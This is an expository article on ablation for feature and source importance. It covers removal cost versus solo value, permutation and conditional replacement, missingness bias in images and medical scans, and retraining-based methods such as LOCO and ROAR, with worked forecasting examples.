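# Ablation as a way to estimate what each information source contributes to a prediction, and where it misleads

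## What does it mean to remove an information source from a predictor?

Ablation is a way to estimate how much an information source contributes to a prediction. An investigator removes the source, runs the predictor without it, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Statisticians do this with columns of data, machine-learning researchers with documents or regions of an image, and psychologists with the cues they show to human judges. The result is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because "how much worse" has several meanings, and readers often use the number from one experiment to answer a question that the experiment wasn't designed to test.

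Suppose a forecaster must estimate the probability that a parliament will pass a certain bill before the end of the year. She reads news about the bill and sees the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the bill passes. The price serves as a rough probability. Her forecasts turn out to be accurate. How much of that accuracy comes from the news, and how much from the price?

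Here, a predictor is anything that turns inputs into a prediction, such as a fitted statistical model, a language model with search tools, or a human forecaster. An information source is an input, or a group of inputs treated as one unit. The investigator chooses the grouping, so "the news" could be one source or four hundred separate articles. A loss is a number that grows with the error of a prediction. For yes-or-no events, a common choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. To ablate a source is to remove it, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure the change in the prediction or its loss.

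An information source here is something the predictor receives when it makes a prediction. One can also trace a prediction to the model's training examples or internal parts. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these three kinds of attribution as separate problems that share a mathematical form.

### From brain lesions to speech recognisers

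The word "ablation" comes from surgery. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) removed parts of animals' nervous systems and inferred what each part did from what the animal could no longer do. Later experimenters added a control called the sham lesion, in which they inserted the instrument without deliberately destroying anything. This separated the effect of losing the tissue from the damage done by the operation itself. Ablating a model's inputs raises a similar problem, because whatever replaces the missing input can itself harm the prediction.

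Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term "ablation" into computing in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program of that decade from Carnegie Mellon University, was built from separate modules, called knowledge sources, which communicated through a shared data structure. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, notes that researchers could remove knowledge sources from Hearsay-II to test their effectiveness. But Reddy adds that the designer of such a system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 workable options each, which makes between a million and a hundred million possible designs, and that the choices interacted, so nobody could evaluate one of them outside the total system. Hearsay-II's knowledge sources were parts of the program rather than inputs to it, but the same caution applies to inputs,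 because an ablation measures a source's effect given everything else the predictor has.

### Removal cost and solo value

Write *v*(*S*) for the accuracy that a predictor achieves when it has the set of sources *S* and no others. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, express this as the expected loss with a minus sign in front:

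*v*(*S*) = −E[loss(prediction from *S*, outcome)]

The minus sign makes *v* go up when the sources are more informative. Two quantities follow from it for any source *i*:

- **Removal cost** = *v*(all sources) − *v*(all sources except *i*)
- **Solo value** = *v*(*i* alone) − *v*(no sources)

The removal effect of a source is how much the predictor's error rises when we remove that source and keep the others. Its solo value is how much the error falls when the predictor has only that source, compared with having none.

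Invented figures for the forecaster show how much the two can differ. Suppose that 40% of the events she forecasts happen, and that she has practised with each set of sources until she makes the best use of it. With no sources, her best forecast is 40% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.240.

| Sources she has | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.240 |
| News | 0.200 |
| Market price | 0.170 |
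| News and market price | 0.160 |

The solo value of the news is 0.240 − 0.200 = 0.040, and its removal cost is 0.170 − 0.160 = 0.010. For the market price, the solo value is 0.070 and the removal cost is 0.040. The news looks four times as valuable when measured by solo value as by removal cost. Both figures are correct, and they differ because traders read the news too, so much of what the forecaster could learn from an article is already in the price.

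The two measures do agree on the order, with the price ahead of the news, and with only two sources they have to. The price leads by 0.030 on solo value and by 0.030 on removal cost, because in both cases the gap works out as *v*(price) − *v*(news). A disagreement about which source comes first needs at least three of them. Give the forecaster a bookmaker's odds on the same bills:

| Sources she has | Brier score |
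|---|---|
| Odds | 0.175 |
| News and odds | 0.163 |
| Market price and odds | 0.168 |
| All three | 0.158 |

Now the rankings come apart:

| Source | Solo value | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Odds | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| News | 0.040 | 0.010 |

The news has the lowest solo value, but removing it worsens the score most. The effect of removing the market price has dropped from 0.040 to 0.005 because the odds can stand in for it, although the price itself hasn't changed. The effect of removing a source therefore means little without a list of what else the predictor had. An editor needs solo values to choose a single feed for a forecaster who has none, but removal effects to decide which of three subscriptions to cancel.

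Unlike real predictors, the forecaster in these tables makes perfect use of whatever information she has. If she overreacted to headlines, removing the news might improve her score, and the removal cost of the news would then be negative. The negative value would reflect her misuse of the news, and the articles might still be full of relevant facts.

### Reliance, information and loss

People use ablation results to answer at least three questions:

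1. How much does this particular predictor rely on the source?
2. How much information does the source carry about the outcome?
3. How much accuracy would go missing if the source became unavailable and the predictor made the best of what remained?

Consider a lazier forecaster. He has all three sources on his desk, copies the market price onto his answer sheet, and never looks at the news or the odds. If someone hides the price, he answers 40%. With the same figures as before, the answers for two of his sources are:

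| Question | News | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance: rise in his own Brier score without the source | 0 | 0.070 |
| Information: solo value for a skilled forecaster | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Loss: removal cost for a skilled forecaster with all three | 0.010 | 0.005 |

An ablation run on this man gives a zero for the news, but news coverage may still affect whether bills pass. Hiding the market price ruins his forecasts, but this doesn't show that every forecaster needs it, since a competent newsroom would forecast almost as well without its market feed.

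*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) formalizes these distinctions by defining when a source is irrelevant in each sense. A source is functionally irrelevant if changing its value while everything else stays fixed never changes the predictor's output. This depends only on the predictor, so one can establish it without observing any outcomes. Statistical irrelevance comes in two forms. A source is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome, and conditionally irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome given all the other inputs. A source is irrelevant to risk (expected loss) if, for a stated loss and class of predictors, the lowest achievable risk is the same with or without it.

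When do these coincide? Conditional and risk-based irrelevance do so if the class of predictors is rich enough to contain the true probabilities, and if the loss is one that only the true probabilities minimise. Both conditions can fail. A class of simple models may have no way to exploit a source that is in fact informative, and the source then looks useless. Squared error on a quantity such as next year's inflation registers only shifts in the average, so a source that revealed how uncertain inflation was, and nothing about its level, would also score zero. (The Brier score escapes this problem, because for a yes-or-no event the average is the whole distribution.)

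Raskutti and colleagues can equate functional with conditional irrelevance only under much stricter conditions. The inputs must determine the outcome without noise, the function under study must be the one that generates the outcome, and the other inputs must not already determine the source. Political forecasting meets hardly any of these conditions, so there is no good reason to expect that what a forecaster relies on will match what is informative.

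They also define causal relevance: a source is causally relevant if changing it would change the outcome. A trader who pushes the price up ten points by buying contracts presumably doesn't make the parliament more likely to pass the bill. Withholding the price from a forecaster can't test for this kind of influence, because it changes only what the forecaster sees.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues used records of 25,535 people from an American health survey to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index. They then scored the inputs with two versions of Shapley values, which average a source's added value over all the orders in which the sources could be supplied. The first version breaks the statistical dependence between inputs, and it gave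 body mass index no credit because the model does not use it. The second keeps that dependence, and it gave body mass index credit because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model does use, so knowing it changes what one should expect the model to predict. Chen and colleagues call the first kind of score true to the model and the second true to the data. Neither score measures how much accuracy the model loses without body mass index. Measuring that would require training another model with body mass index included and checking whether it predicts deaths better. The gain might be small, since the model already has waist circumference.

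Chen and colleagues think the application should decide whether scores are true to the model or true to the data. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the scores should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that govern a drug response isn't interested in one particular fitted model, so the scores should be true to the data. They support each recommendation with an experiment, but the loan experiment is less convincing. In it, they reset applicants' features to the average in order of importance, and the model-true ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. But for a linear model, the model-true score is the change produced by resetting the feature, so this ranking was almost certain to do better. In the gene experiment, they could check the rankings against a known answer, because they had simulated the drug response from 40 of 1,000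 genes, using real expression data from leukaemia patients. The data-true ranking found more of the 40. The choice of model also affected this result, since a training penalty that spreads weight over correlated genes let the model itself divide credit among them.

Measuring reliance requires rerunning the predictor on altered inputs. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for people who cannot do this, for example because the model belongs to someone else. It estimates importance from only the data and the recorded predictions, so its scores can only be true to the data. Even when the investigator can rerun the predictor, the answer depends on how they remove the source. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, states that scores based on changes in loss quantify reliance under a particular removal scheme and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

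### The choices that define an ablation

Covert and colleagues reviewed the literature on explaining machine-learning models and found 26 methods that all work by removing inputs, though many have names that don't make this obvious. An investigator specifies each method by making three choices: how to remove the inputs, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
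|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set the input to zero | One prediction | Remove one input at a time |
| Permutation test | Substitute values from other cases | Loss over a dataset | Remove one input at a time |
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Train a separate model | Loss over a dataset | Remove one input at a time |
| Univariate predictors | Train a separate model | Loss over a dataset | Supply one input at a time |
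| SHAP | Average over plausible values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Average over plausible values | Loss over a dataset | Shapley value |

The permutation test and leave-one-covariate-out differ only in how they remove the input, and SHAP and SAGE differ only in the behaviour they measure. Leave-one-covariate-out and univariate predictors both use separately trained models, but leave-one-covariate-out measures how much performance drops without an input, while univariate predictors measure how well that input predicts on its own.

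Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the investigator must choose how to construct a version of the model that works without it. Covert and colleagues require that this version's output stay the same whatever value the removed input had. Some established methods fail this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph, for instance, leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the model still has some of the information the investigator meant to remove.

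Depending on the behaviour chosen, ablation measures either a change in the prediction or a change in its accuracy. Suppose the forecaster gives the bill 70% with the news and 55% without it. The news moved her forecast by 15 points, but whether it helped depends on what the parliament did. Over many bills, the news might move her forecasts a lot in both directions without making them more accurate. The movement is useful for explaining why she said 70%, but deciding whether to pay for the news requires looking at the loss.

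Summaries differ in how many values of *v*(*S*) they use. There is one value for every combination of sources, so three sources give 8 values and twenty give more than a million. Removal costs use only the full set and the sets with one source missing, while solo values use only the single sources and the empty set. Exact Shapley values use every combination, so people usually approximate them.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) stress in *Explaining by Removing*, a longer version of the work, that the choices are independent, so any way of removing inputs can go with any behaviour and any summary. They try more than 60 new combinations. They also connect the whole family to John Stuart Mill's much older method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance except one. Ablation is not confined to machine learning because, as they point out, it applies to any function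 that can accommodate missing inputs. A person can do that more easily than most models, since the investigator can simply not show her the price. Mill's condition is harder to meet, because if she saw the price yesterday, or reads an article that quotes it, the two cases differ by less than the investigator thinks.

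## What should take the place of the removed input?

A regression that multiplies the market price by a coefficient needs a number for that price, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. Removing an input from such a model therefore means replacing it, and the result depends heavily on the replacement value the investigator chooses.

A small example shows how heavily. Let an outcome be the sum of two inputs and some noise:

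*Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise

Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise is independent of them. The model predicts *X*₁ + *X*₂, so its only errors come from the noise. An investigator now removes *X*₁ without changing the model (a frozen ablation) and supplies a replacement *Z*. The prediction becomes *Z* + *X*₂, and the error becomes (*X*₁ − *Z*) + noise. The noise adds as much to the mean squared error as it did before, so the removal raises that error by

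E[(*X*₁ − *Z*)²]

which is the average squared distance between the true value and its stand-in. Four common choices of *Z* give 2, 1, 0.38 and 0.19.

### Four stand-ins for the same input

The simplest replacement is a constant *c*, which raises the error by the variance of *X*₁ plus the squared distance between *c* and the mean of *X*₁. Here the mean is 0, so using zero or the average raises the error by 1. If *X*₁ had a mean of 5, the average would still add 1, but zero would add 1 + 25 = 26. Zero is therefore neutral only if the units happen to put the mean at zero. Under squared error, the average is the least damaging constant for this model, and the increase of 1 measures how much worse the model would predict if it had to treat every case as typical on *X*₁.

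Shuffling is the best-known alternative. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and it is now usually called permutation importance. The investigator shuffles the *X*₁ values among the cases, so that each case keeps its own *X*₂ and outcome but receives some other case's *X*₁. Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* describes a close variant that draws several random replacements for each case from the recorded values and averages the rise in loss. Either way, the replacement has the same distribution as *X*₁ but is useless for predicting that case's outcome. In the example, *X*₁ and *Z* are independent with variance 1 each, so their difference has variance 1 + 1 = 2. Half of this comes from losing *X*₁, and the other half is noise that the shuffle adds, because the model gives the random value the same weight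 it gave the real one. An engineer could use the figure of 2 to predict what would happen if the data feed for *X*₁ became scrambled and nobody noticed.

A conditional draw replaces *X*₁ with a value *Z* drawn from the values that *X*₁ takes in cases with the same *X*₂. The best linear prediction of *X*₁ from *X*₂ is 0.9*X*₂, and its error has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. *X*₁ and *Z* share this prediction but have independent errors, so their difference has variance 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. The conditional draw measures how much the model depends on the part of *X*₁ that cannot be predicted from *X*₂, using only cases that could really occur.

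With the conditional average, the investigator replaces *X*₁ with the guess based on *X*₂, *Z* = 0.9*X*₂. Error rises by 0.19, all of it from the part of *X*₁ that the guess misses. This is the increase from losing *X*₁ when the replacement is as accurate as *X*₂ allows. For this model, retraining on *X*₂ alone raises error by the same amount.

Random draws raise the loss exactly twice as much as the corresponding averages do, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derive the general formula for a fitted linear model. Shuffling an input with coefficient β raises the loss by 2β² times the input's variance, and a conditional draw raises it by 2β² times the variance that the other inputs leave unexplained. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*,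 similarly prove that under squared error, the permutation importance of any perfect predictor is twice the "total index", an older measure from the study of computer simulations. The doubling doesn't alter a ranking, but it matters when comparing figures across studies. Averaging the model's predictions over many draws before computing the loss removes the injected noise and gives 1 where permutation importance gives 2.

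Averaging the inputs gives the same result as averaging the predictions if the model is linear, but can give a different result for other models. For example, if *X*₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, a model that predicts *X*₁² returns 0 at the average input, although its predictions average 1.

### Impossible cases

Shuffling breaks the link between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it creates cases that rarely or never occur in reality. If the inputs in the example follow a normal distribution, they lie more than 2 units apart in about one real case in 130,000, but in about one case in six after shuffling. In an example from Hooker and Mentch, shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also uses a patient's sex means the model must make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

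The model *X*₁ + *X*₂ comes to no harm, because it is correct even for impossible cases. But training data can't guarantee this. Imagine a second model with a fault: it predicts *X*₁ + *X*₂, plus 10 whenever the two inputs are more than 2 apart. On real data the fault almost never shows, and it raises the mean squared error by less than 0.001. An ablation can make it very visible:

| Replacement for *X*₁ | Rise in error, sound model | Rise in error, faulty model |
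|---|---|---|
| Shuffled value | 2 | 17.7 |
| Average | 1 | 5.5 |
| Conditional draw | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Conditional average | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The two models are practically interchangeable in use, yet shuffling makes *X*₁ look almost nine times as important to the faulty model as to the other. Replacing *X*₁ with its average also distorts the estimate, because an input with *X*₁ = 0 and *X*₂ = 2.5 is off-distribution too, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data.

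Real models also have such faults, though less clear-cut ones. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five inputs had a weight of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases, repeated the simulation 50 times, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. With independent inputs, all three kinds of model gave the correct order. Hooker and Mentch then set the correlation between the first two inputs to 0.9 and changed nothing else. The forests and networks now ranked those two above the other inputs with a weight of 1, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2, while the linear models kept the original order.

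They trace the error to extrapolation. A decision tree predicts by averaging training cases that fall in the same region. If a query pairs a high first input with a low second one, no training case is close by, so the tree averages distant ones, and the prediction can jump even when the shuffled input has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks trained on different samples disagree more as the query moves away from the training data. Both effects increase the measured error, and permutation importance includes that increase in the input's score.

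Borgonovo and colleagues reran this simulation and compared the scores with what they call the ground truth, which comes from a conditional draw. For the two correlated inputs, this true score falls from 0.1667 at zero correlation to 0.0332 at 0.9. Hooker and Mentch instead judged the shuffled rankings against the weights. By that standard, the first input is as important as the third at any correlation, whereas by the conditional draw it is about a fifth as important at a correlation of 0.9, because the second input can largely stand in for it. A linear model with the right weights makes no extrapolation error, so when shuffling gives it a score near 0.1667, that score is a correct answer to the scrambled-feed question. The random forest's inflated scores are wrong by either standard.

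On real data the distortion can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with pairwise interactions to a dataset of 506 Boston housing records. Shuffling the variable for land zoning raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is only 84, so after the shuffle the model was far worse than always guessing the average value. When they restricted the shuffle to plausible combinations, the score for zoning fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important inputs. Shapley values calculated by mixing inputs from different cases were distorted in the same way. For one home valued at 8.8, some of the predictions used to calculate them were close to −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same data suffered much less, as expected, because its predictions are averages of real house values.

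### Blank patches and missing words

To remove part of an image, researchers usually black it out, fill it with grey or the dataset's average colour, or blur it. But a network trained on complete photographs may not treat any of these as missing information.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the damage on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, either in random order or guided by a rough measure of each patch's relevance. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete rectangular image, but could omit them for ViT-S, a vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches.

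As the black area grew, ResNet-50's predictions shifted toward a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, they had little to do with what the photograph showed. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares were causing the changes. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. The transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class. Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels caused much the same bias in ResNet-50 as black did. Blurring, which removes only part of the information, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

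The main comparison changes two things at once, the network and the way of removing patches. Jain and colleagues therefore also ran the transformer with black patches. It did better than ResNet-50 but worse than it had with the patches left out, so both the network and the method of removal matter. Nor does a stable prediction prove that a removal was neutral, since losing half a photograph ought to change some answers. The drift toward mazes and crosswords is better evidence, because those are the classes that a grid of black squares resembles. (The outline of a removed region can also give away what was there.)

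This bias can make an explanation little better than a random one. The popular method LIME switches regions of an image off many times and fits a simple model to find out which ones mattered. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50, filling the removed regions with each of eight colours. The regions LIME picked with one colour matched those it picked with another barely more often than random choices would. When the researchers removed the regions LIME ranked highest, the prediction changed about as fast as when they removed random ones.

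Vision transformers have this problem too. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour in view, the transformer classified the scan as "healthy".

They also found the bias in text and tables. For a language model answering medical questions, they compared deleting words outright to substituting a meaningless placeholder for each one. The replacement methods gave inconsistent results across their datasets. Deletion has problems too, because it shifts the position of every later word and can leave a fluent sentence with a new meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the committee did not approve the bill" gives the model false information rather than less information. For tables, some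 models accept blank cells directly, but this built-in handling made the bias worse on two of the three datasets.

To reduce the bias that ablation introduces, Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to the model's outputs, so that its predictions on ablated inputs better match its predictions on complete ones. The correction takes little compute, and in their tests it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. But they measure bias by how far the overall frequency of each predicted class shifts after random removals, and some of that shift may be a legitimate response to missing evidence. A correction fitted to restore the original predictions could therefore hide a real loss of information along with the artefact.

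### Black regions in medical scans

Black already has a meaning in some medical images, so it may not be a neutral replacement. Han and Kim's *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that use ultrasound films of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. It tests whether the models use the ventricle at all. Blacking out the ventricle would leave a dark hole in the image, and a model could respond to the hole itself. Han and Kim therefore filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the same scan, which keeps the brightness but destroys the structure. They rejected black on principle and didn't measure how large its effect would have been. As a control, their version of the sham lesion, they replaced a region of equal area elsewhere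 in the image.

When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only two of each clip's 32 frames, the two in which experts had traced it, a video transformer appeared to ignore it. The model's estimate moved by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.0182 for the control region. In 95% of cases, neither replacing the ventricle nor replacing the region that an explanation method had singled out moved the prediction. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the prediction moved twice as far as it did for the control region, and the share of cases in which neither region moved it fell to 62%. For a convolutional network, replacing the ventricle in every frame moved the prediction six times as far as replacing the control region.

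The two experiments lead to opposite conclusions because 30 intact frames can make up for two damaged ones. Replacing two frames shows whether the model needs the ventricle in those frames, but little about whether it needs the ventricle at all. Even the whole-clip version can mislead, as Han and Kim acknowledge. Their fill preserves brightness, so a model that relied only on the position of the dark area would appear not to use the ventricle.

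Replacing an input with zeros or a blank can mislead when absence is itself informative. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal contractions have failed. Replacing such a recording with zeros doesn't remove the sign of disease and may reproduce it. Similarly, a forecaster who finds an empty news page may reasonably infer that nothing has happened to the bill.

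Geiger and colleagues propose replacing the scan with a healthy version of itself made by a generative model. They tested this with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the real one. The reference stands for the absence of the input. With zeros as the reference, 85% of the importance in the pressure recordings fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased. With a generated healthy version, this share fell to 72% at best. It fell from 92% to 85% for chest X-rays and from 65% to 60% for brain scans.

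These gains are modest, and they measure agreement with experts rather than what the model uses. Han and Kim found that, for their transformer, overlap between an explanation and the traced ventricle was no better than chance at predicting whether the model depended on the ventricle in a given case. Geiger and colleagues also tried ablation tests, but the results changed with the fill value and they found no clear criterion for choosing one, so they declined to rank the methods that way. Substituting a healthy version of the scan also tests something narrower than removal does, namely what distinguishes this patient from the same patient without the disease, which is probably what a doctor wants to know.

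### Is a plausible replacement the right one?

The best argument for conditional replacement is that it follows the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a bill a 0.8 chance of passing when the market price is high and 0.3 when it is low, and that among bills with similar news the price is high 40% of the time. Someone who has only the news should then estimate the chance as 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Any other estimate would be inconsistent with these probabilities. Covert and colleagues argue more generally that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove inputs that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Under certain conditions, this method also lets investigators interpret the resulting scores as amounts of information.

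However, conditional replacement needs a model of the inputs. In the worked example a single correlation was enough. For a photograph or a week of news, someone has to build a generator, and its errors affect the estimate. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) write in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, the published version of the earlier paper, that variable importance "requires at least one more model". Borgonovo and colleagues build theirs by transforming every input to a normal distribution, predicting each input from the others, shuffling the prediction errors among cases and adding them back. They prove that this reproduces the true distribution if a particular kind of dependence, a Gaussian copula, links the inputs. They also tried a second method with the same guarantee. Although both methods avoid unrestricted shuffling, on the Boston data the first gave zoning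 a score of 0.72 and the second gave it 54, which is 75 times as high.

Even with a perfect generator, conditional replacement can conceal what the model does. On the same data, a model that predicts 2*X*₁ and ignores *X*₂ has a mean squared error of 0.2, apart from the noise. Replacing *X*₁ with its conditional average changes the prediction to 1.8*X*₂, whose error is also 0.2. Removing *X*₁ this way therefore doesn't change the error, although *X*₁ is the only input the model uses. Shuffling *X*₁, by contrast, raises the error by 7.6. Similarly, a good infill program asked to complete an image of a dog without a snout will paint in a snout. The classifier's answer then hardly changes, even if it relies on the snout, because the program can infer the snout from the rest of the dog.

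Conditional replacement can also credit an input that the model never uses. If both inputs are missing, the best prediction of the output of the model 2*X*₁ is 0, with an error of 3.8. Supplying *X*₂ alone allows a good guess at *X*₁ and reduces the error to 0.2, so *X*₂ gets a solo value of 3.6. This is how body mass index received credit in the mortality model of Chen and colleagues. The credit is reasonable if the question is how much information an input carries, but it would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode.

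Borgonovo and colleagues note that the average squared change in prediction under free shuffling is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the shuffled input. The regulator can therefore use shuffling to check whether the model uses the postcode at all, but not to measure how much that use matters for real applicants. The check also assumes that the lender hasn't prepared for it. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a developer can exploit artificial inputs to build a model that hides its use of race or gender, for instance by not using them whenever an input looks like part of an audit. An auditor who relies on impossible applicants makes the audit easy for such a model to detect.

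## Should the predictor be retrained after the removal?

The worked example used a frozen ablation, which puts replacement values into a model trained on the real input and does not retrain it. This estimates how much worse an existing predictor gets when the source disappears. A refitted ablation retrains the predictor without the source and compares the two versions, so the investigator does not have to choose a replacement. It estimates how well one can predict without the source.

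Removing a source can raise error much more when the predictor has no time to adapt. If the market price is hidden on the morning of the forecast, the Brier score of the forecaster who copies it rises by 0.070, as in the earlier table. If his editor cancels the price feed a month ahead, he has time to start copying the bookmaker's odds, and his score rises by only 0.005, from 0.170 to 0.175. An editor worried about an outage tonight needs the first, frozen figure, while the refitted figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to renew the subscription.

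Weather researchers run frozen ablations, which they call data denial. They withhold one type of observation and measure how much worse the estimate of the current atmosphere gets. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) compares two AI models that receive the same satellite observations, one trained only on real observations and the other on both real and simulated ones. The model with the extra training data was more accurate, but it also lost much more accuracy when the researchers withheld data from certain instruments, such as the microwave sounders for temperature and humidity. Presumably it had learned to get more out of those instruments, which made them look more valuable.

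### Leave-one-covariate-out

The best-known refitted ablation is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input). Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed it in a form that works with any learning procedure:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves.
2. Train a model *μ* on one half, using all the inputs.
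3. Delete input *j* and train a second model *μ*₋ⱼ on the same half with the same procedure.
4. For each case in the other half, calculate how much further the second model misses the outcome:

Δⱼ = |*Y* − *μ*₋ⱼ(*X*)| − |*Y* − *μ*(*X*)|

5. Take the mean or median of Δⱼ, to which one can attach a confidence interval.

Other losses can replace the absolute error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that with squared error, LOCO is, up to scaling, a version of *R*² (the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains) that doesn't assume a linear model.

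Because Δⱼ has a value for every case, it can also show where an input matters. Lei and colleagues simulated an outcome with six inputs, three of which affected it. One of the three mattered only when it was negative and another only when it was positive. Their intervals for Δⱼ rose above zero in the ranges where each input had its effect, and all included zero for the other three inputs.

In the correlated-inputs example, where *Y* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + noise, a model retrained without *X*₁ predicts 1.9*X*₂, because it now also uses *X*₂ to estimate *X*₁. The only added error comes from the part of *X*₁ that can't be predicted from *X*₂, so the mean squared error rises by 0.19, the same as when *X*₁ is replaced with its conditional average given *X*₂.

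*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves a general version of this match. If both models are the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy (a common loss for classifiers), LOCO equals the increase in loss from averaging the full model's predictions over the conditional distribution of the missing input. LOCO therefore gives the same result as a perfect conditional replacement without requiring a model of the inputs. For such models, a non-zero LOCO implies that the input carries information about the outcome that the other inputs don't. Under cross-entropy, a LOCO of zero also implies that it carries no such information.

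Real learning procedures usually fall short of the best possible model, and the two kinds of ablation can then give very different results. Suppose a procedure keeps only the single input that predicts best in its training sample. On the correlated data it might pick *X*₁ and predict 1.9*X*₁. Setting *X*₁ to its average in this frozen model raises the squared error by 3.61. If the procedure runs again without *X*₁, it picks *X*₂ and predicts as well as before, so LOCO is zero for *X*₁, the only input the original model uses. A regulator therefore can't tell from a LOCO of zero whether a lender's model uses postcodes.

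LOCO can also miss information that a procedure is unable to exploit. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) calculated LOCO with six learning procedures on simulated data in which they knew how important each input was. In simulations where the outcome was a sum of products of inputs, they took as many of the inputs LOCO ranked highest as there were relevant inputs, and measured the share that were relevant. This share averaged 79 to 83% with flexible procedures, but only about 37% with elastic net, a penalised linear regression.

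The settings of the second training run also matter. To save time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen chose the settings for boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees) once, with all inputs, and reused them for every refit. When they trained these trees on one input at a time, some inputs got negative values. They suggest that the reused settings made the restricted models overfit. In LOCO, a badly tuned second model would instead make the removed input look more valuable than it is.

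Hooker and Mentch compared results with and without retraining on hourly bicycle rental data with 14 inputs. To retrain, they shuffled an input and trained a new random forest on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of inputs the same but makes one of them useless. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it without retraining the forest, but as quite unimportant after retraining. Other inputs, such as the time of year, can presumably supply much of the same information.

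### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining became an influential way to test attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's answer. Researchers had been blanking out the pixels that a method ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. But blanked images are unlike the ones the classifier was trained on, so accuracy may fall whichever pixels are removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to address this problem.

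They used each of 18 attribution methods to rank the pixels of every training and test image in three collections of photographs, and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour. Then they trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating the training five times for each setting. If a method identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should reduce accuracy sharply. For comparison, they also removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge filter, neither of which depends on the classifier.

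Removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet images reduced the original classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images and not from the loss of information.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet accuracy after removing the top 90% and retraining |
|---|---|
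| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| At random | 63.53% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% |

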